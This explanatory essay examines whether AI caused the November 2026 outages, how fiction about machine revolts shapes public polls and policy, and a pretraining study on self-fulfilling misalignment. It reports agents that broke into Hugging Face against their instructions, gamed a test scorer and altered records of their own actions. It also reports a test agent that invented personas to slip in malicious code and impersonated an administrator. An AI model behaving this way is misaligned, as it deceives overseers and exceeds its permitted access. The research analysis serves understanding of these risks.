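Microsoft had ruled out AI three days before Mullin's interview. In a statement on 13 November, quoted in *What caused massive Microsoft outage?* (2026), the company blamed a problem introduced during an earlier network-capacity upgrade. ETV Bharat's *Hidden Soft Error, Heavy Load Among 3 Factors Caused Microsoft Outage* (2026) reproduces a Microsoft executive's fuller explanation from 16 November. An update in July had contained a hidden flaw that was worse on newer machines with more processor cores, while Microsoft's load tests had focused on weaker machines.

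About 15 hours before the outage, Teams traffic moved onto the affected system. Nearly 14% of that system's server capacity was already out of service for an unrelated reason. When servers began to fail, ordinary traffic-management software automatically sent their users to healthy ones, which then failed too. At the worst point, more than 80% of the affected servers had stopped responding. Microsoft has since published its full incident report, and Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026) gives the same causes.

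**The FAA** took longer to explain its failure. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Congress on 1 December that a technician from the contractor L3Harris had tried to install a router in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October and given up. The technician tried again on 13 November, unaware that a fault in the fibre-optic line prevented the router from configuring itself properly. According to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*, the technician "ultimately forced it through". This set off a flood of messages over a backup copper line. The messages spread through the network and disrupted the control centres.

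L3Harris instead blamed an incompatibility between two types of router, and said a recent switch from copper to fibre had made it worse (Hanson, *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling*, 2026). The owner of the company that makes the routers had said earlier that its equipment was working as configured (Outlook India, *US Outages 2026*, 2026). All three had reasons to shift the blame, and the government also had a reason to emphasise old equipment, because it was asking Congress for $50 billion to modernise air traffic control. The FAA's analysis is still preliminary, but none of these accounts involves AI, and the FAA and L3Harris agree that a flood of messages overwhelmed the network.

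**JPMorgan and United** have said much less. The bank told reporters that the problem was a "software bug", according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports ‘software bug’ is disrupting transactions*. AI could still have written the faulty code, since programmers now use agents for much of their work. Even so, a bug in AI-written code would be an ordinary fault unless the AI had introduced it against instructions.

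The run of failures also looked longer than it was. Customers of Bank of America and Wells Fargo also complained on Monday, and the post on X counted those banks alongside Chase. ConsumerAffairs' *Bank and United Airlines outages extend a string of infrastructure disruptions* cautions that these complaints did not show separate failures at each bank. JPMorgan said payments at other banks might have been slow if Chase was on one side of the transaction.

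### Where AI did play a part

AI did contribute indirectly to another outage that week. On 17 November, the National Security Agency's internal network went down. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had not come back up properly after staff installed urgent security fixes. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* explains that AI had helped find the flaws that the fixes addressed, which were in PHP, a programming language that most websites use. Mother Jones' *It feels like everything is breaking, and it's not even hackers* (2026) noted at the time that no other recent outage had been explicitly and publicly linked to AI.

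Some experts and officials suspected that the same rush to install fixes caused several of the outages. *Patching in the AI age* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws in November, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. It quoted a security executive who said that emergency fixes often reach essential systems within hours, without full testing. On 18 November, *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026) reported growing agreement with this theory in Washington.

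The theory fits the NSA outage but not the two best-documented failures. The FAA's contractor was installing a router, and Microsoft's flaw dated from July, months before the urgent PHP fixes. Mullin's contact may have been partly right that AI is making changes necessary faster than old systems can handle them. But at the NSA, the AI found the flaws and people decided how quickly to install the fixes.

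### What to ask of such a report

The drone story described an event that never happened. The outages were real, but there was no evidence that AI caused them. People also had better reason to suspect AI in 2026 than in 2023, because OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's servers four months earlier. That made an AI cause more plausible in general, but it was not evidence about any particular outage.

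A calculation with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose someone thinks that rogue AI causes one major outage in 1,000, and raises this to one in 100 after the Hugging Face attack. Investigators then find a faulty installation that seems to explain an outage. If they would find such a fault in 95% of ordinary outages but in only 5% of those caused by rogue AI, the chance that rogue AI caused this one falls to about one in 1,900. The findings should therefore end her suspicion, though it was reasonable before the investigation.

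Four questions help to separate a documented incident from a story:

| Question | Drone story | November outages | Hugging Face attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who observed it? | Nobody | Nobody reported seeing an AI system cause the four failures | Staff at both companies |
| Do logs exist? | No, because there was no test | Investigators traced technical faults and reported no sign of rogue AI | Yes, including the agents' written reasoning |
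| Does an ordinary fault explain it? | There was no event to explain | Yes for the FAA and Microsoft, and probably for the others | Weak containment explains the escape but not the choice of target |
| Was it a test? | No, a thought experiment | No | Yes, but the agents attacked real servers |

A speaker's rank is a poor substitute for having seen the events firsthand. Hamilton was responsible for testing AI, but he had not seen this test. Mullin's contact apparently owned a technology company, but Mullin did not suggest that the man had examined any of the failed systems.

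Logs are stronger evidence, but the company with the most to lose often controls them, and some of OpenAI's agents altered records of their own actions, so it matters whether outsiders have seen the logs. An ordinary explanation should also account for the details. The FAA's network stabilised when technicians blocked the sites in Arkansas and Texas where they suspected the trouble had started. The superintelligence theory did not predict this, but it is what one would expect if equipment at those sites was flooding the network.

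An early report can be credible even if it is incomplete. When Hugging Face announced the break-in, it did not know whose AI system had attacked it, but it had detected the intrusion itself and had records to examine.

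## What stories of rogue machines do to expectations

The story of the drone that killed its operator first appeared under a heading about Skynet, and its plot was familiar from the *Terminator* films. Such stories may affect how people judge real AI, what governments do about it, and even how AI models behave. Researchers have described the stories in detail but have much less evidence about their effects.

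### The plot of the machine revolt

One such description is *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which the Royal Society, Britain's national science academy, published in 2018 with the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. It summarises four workshops with more than 150 academics, journalists, policymakers and others, and focuses on the English-speaking West.

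Stories about intelligent machines are much older than computers. In the *Iliad*, golden attendants serve the god Hephaestus, and in another legend he makes Talos, a bronze giant who throws stones at pirates. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) became the model for later stories of creations that turn on their makers. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", the robots destroy their masters. Machines also turn on their makers in *Terminator* and *Westworld*.

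The machines usually have human bodies, partly because films need actors. The stories also tend towards extremes of hope or fear. Workshop participants discussed a scheme that matches each hope with a fear, and Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal summarised it in *Nature* in 2018. AI might give people much longer lives but cause them to lose their humanity. It might free them from work but make them obsolete, or satisfy their desires but leave them with no need for one another. It might also defend them, but then enslave or destroy them.

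Only the last of these fears involves a revolt. Obsolescence is closer to losing control gradually, by handing over too many decisions. In E.M. Forster's *The Machine Stops*, for example, people depend on a vast machine and worship it until it fails. But films about gradual decline, such as doctors slowly getting worse at spotting tumours, are harder to sell. The Royal Society points out that conflict holds an audience's attention and that studios prefer films that resemble earlier successes.

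Real incidents do not fit the plot of a machine revolt very well either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face disobeyed their instructions, but there were hundreds of them, they had no bodies, and they were trying to fool the scorer of a test. Someone who expects a single machine that hates people might not recognise that as dangerous. They might also wrongly suspect AI when an ordinary fault, such as a badly installed router, grounds the country's planes.

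Japanese stories about robots can be friendlier than American ones. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the Terminator with Doraemon, a robot cat. If fiction strongly shaped attitudes, Japanese people should be less afraid of AI than Americans, other things being equal, but the workshops behind the report did not test this.

### Polls before and after July 2026

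Pollsters have repeated a few questions often enough to show whether Americans' views changed after the Hugging Face attack.

Pew Research Center (2026) regularly asks whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The "more concerned" share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022. It jumped to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has hardly changed since. The latest survey, of 3,488 adults on 22–28 June 2026, about two weeks before the attack, again found 52%. The *Terminator* films date back to 1984, so they cannot by themselves explain a jump in 2023.

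Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from 30 September, found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives. Quinnipiac describes this as little changed from its poll of 30 March, before the attack. The attack and the warnings that followed therefore seem to have had little effect on what people expect from AI in their own lives, though they could have changed views about more distant dangers.

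In 2023 YouGov asked 20,810 American adults how concerned they were about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while among conservatives it went from 45% to 44%. YouGov had already reported growing concern among Americans in 2025, so some of the increase came before the attack. Liberals and conservatives have presumably seen many of the same films, so films are a poor explanation for why only liberals became more worried.

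Other polls from 2026 are hard to compare because they asked different questions. Jain (2026), in *NEW POLL*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June, in which 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a Politico poll of 2,064 adults from mid-September, in which 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These percentages don't show that fear nearly tripled over the summer, because people can be concerned about something they consider unlikely, as most people who buy fire insurance are.

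Americans also seem to fear people misusing AI more than a machine revolt. When Quinnipiac asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. The 33% leaves out anyone who worries about agents but worries more about misuse. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most Americans said they worried about AI acting on its own to harm people.

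The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who brought up *Terminator* himself and said, "People relate to that." The film gave him a way to talk about AI, but his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

In 2023 a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI already posed risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replied that people could care about both present and future risks, and about the connections between them. The editorial's concern depends partly on whether frightening people about the future makes them care less about present harms such as biased software.

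A survey cannot easily test whether alarming stories make people worry about AI, because people who already worry may also pay more attention to such stories. An experiment avoids this problem by controlling who sees which stories. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, showing them different accounts of AI's risks. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports that concern about present harms remained high even after people read dramatic warnings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes in its review of the research that the warnings did make people more concerned about catastrophe. But participants still gave priority to bias, misinformation and job losses.

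This is good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, but it does not show what happens in institutions, where attention and money are more limited. A minister may have time for only one AI bill, and a foundation that funds research on extinction cannot spend the same money on studying biased hiring software. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas have made existing social and environmental harms less visible. The experiments could not test that claim. They also tested warnings about AI rather than novels or films, so they provide little evidence of how a lifetime of stories about robot rebellions affects people.

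Hoes announced the result online by saying people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, welcomed the finding but called the phrase "totally inappropriate". The objection is reasonable, because calling a warning science fiction encourages people to dismiss it for resembling a film instead of asking whether the evidence supports it.

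### From worry to policy

The Royal Society says that misleading stories can influence policymakers, either directly or by appealing to voters. False fears might then lead governments to over-regulate AI or spend money on the wrong problems. These conclusions from expert workshops are plausible, but the workshops did not trace any law or budget to a story.

The workshops also considered earlier technologies, which offer mixed lessons. Some participants thought fear of nuclear power had been partly helpful, because it led people in the field to make safety part of their culture. In the debate about genetically modified crops, arguments about safety became mixed up with fears of corporate control, which drew attention away from the crops' actual risks and benefits.

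Extinction may also seem too remote to move voters. In Jain's survey, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not put AI in their top two. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have not produced sustained mobilisation, partly because people avoid thinking about death and do not see how the story involves them. They found that concern rises when messages deal with nearer harms, such as job losses and damage to mental health. Some of them work for groups that campaign on AI, so they have a practical reason to want messages that work, but also a stake in the answer.

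Even widespread worry has not led to strict rules in the United States. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. The day before it published that figure, Trump and six company leaders signed an unenforceable accord. The pauses in 2026 mostly followed incidents and test results, which probably influenced the companies more than any story did.

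### The word "rogue"

In August 2026, Tom's Guide's *AI gone wild* observed that anyone following the news "might think the robots are staging a rebellion". Many headlines that summer used the word "rogue". Glyn Moody's Techdirt article *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes good clickbait but obscures important issues. Moody does not think the incidents were trivial, and the article describes them at length and reports researchers' calls for a slowdown.

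The word "rogue" can obscure the company's part in what happened. When a bank blames a loss on a rogue trader, it suggests that one bad employee was responsible, and people may forget to ask who set his limits and who was supposed to be checking. A headline about rogue agents leaves out that OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks, switched off their safeguards and let a test continue after staff had found its agents using a message board. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* likewise warns that organisations may exaggerate how independent AI systems are and hide the human decisions behind them. It leaves open how much such language changes what people think.

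There is also an argument for using the word "rogue": the usual alternatives can be too mild. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, one agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people to persuade a real volunteer to approve the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The OpenAI agents that took over a German wiki created an account that imitated an administrator's name, replacing one letter with a nearly identical Cyrillic one. "Malfunction" suggests something like a frozen screen, and "containment failure" describes only what the people did wrong. Neither term conveys that the agents deceived people or broke rules, which matters whether or not an AI model can intend anything in the human sense.

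Writers can avoid most of the dispute with a plain sentence such as "OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face against their instructions", which names the company and makes clear that the agents disobeyed, without claiming that they were malicious. Its length may be why headline writers use "rogue AI" instead.

### Danger as advertising

Some critics think talk of catastrophe helps AI companies sell their products by making the technology seem very powerful. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyses a version of this argument, in which talk of existential risk increases hype and investment and so distracts from present harms. It replies that the causation may run the other way, with ChatGPT attracting interest and investment, and faster development then making more people worry about existential risk. It also argues that extra investment would not necessarily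 distract from current harms, but accepts that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract from current harms.

If the warnings are meant as advertising, they do not seem to be winning over the public. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings* reports an Opinium poll in which almost one in four British adults said that such warnings had made them use AI less or stop. Some of them may be wrong about why they changed their habits, or may not have changed them at all.

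Investors and governments may react differently from ordinary customers. A company that calls its model too dangerous to release is also telling investors that the model is unusually capable, so the advertising theory is more plausible for these audiences. But the theory has no bearing on whether a particular warning is true. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had no product to sell, and they also found its scale alarming.

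### Stories in the training data

Stories might also affect AI systems directly. A language model learns by predicting text, and its training data include novels about murderous computers, news reports about them and research papers on how AI might deceive people. If most of the AI systems in that text behave badly, a model acting as an AI assistant may imitate them. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

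In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea by training several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model learns, and trained on about 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. Only the text about AI was meant to differ. One model trained on ordinary web text. Another trained on text with most discussion of AI removed, along with text about sinister non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Two more trained on the ordinary text plus artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved badly for one model and well for the other. These documents imitated news articles, research papers, science fiction and film plots.

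The researchers then gave the models thousands of short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action. The artificial documents covered situations similar to those in the first set of questions but not the second.

| Text about AI in the training data | Questions similar to the artificial documents | Other questions |
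|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Extra bad examples had a modest effect, and only on questions like those in the documents. Good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to other questions. They also worked better than removing text about AI. Many of them showed an AI system considering a harmful action and rejecting it, so a story can include the danger and still help.

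Companies train a model further before release to make it a useful and safe assistant. The researchers did a simple version of this and told the models to be helpful, honest and harmless. Afterwards, the ordinary model still chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model that had seen good examples. The model with extra bad examples also ended up behaving better than the ordinary one, perhaps because further training corrects bad behaviour more easily once a model has learned to recognise it. Adding the bad examples only near the end of the initial training did have a lasting effect.

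There are good reasons not to apply these percentages to current products. A model that picked answers at random would choose the bad action 50% of the time, so 45% and 51% are both close to chance. Choosing between two written answers is also very different from working for days with real tools. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models were far behind the best ones and that leading companies use much more extensive further training. Good examples also did not stop models trained on a narrow kind of unsafe behaviour from misbehaving more widely.

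The experiment does not separate fiction from other writing about AI either. The filter removed news and safety research as well as stories, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from removing the stories. The added text was equivalent to roughly 40,000 novels, assuming about three-quarters of a word per token, so one more film about a robot uprising is unlikely to make a measurable difference.

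Stories can therefore influence a small model's answers, at least when they are part of a large body of text about AI, but nobody has shown that they caused any of the incidents of 2026. OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face attack points to a more direct influence, training that had sometimes rewarded models for cheating.
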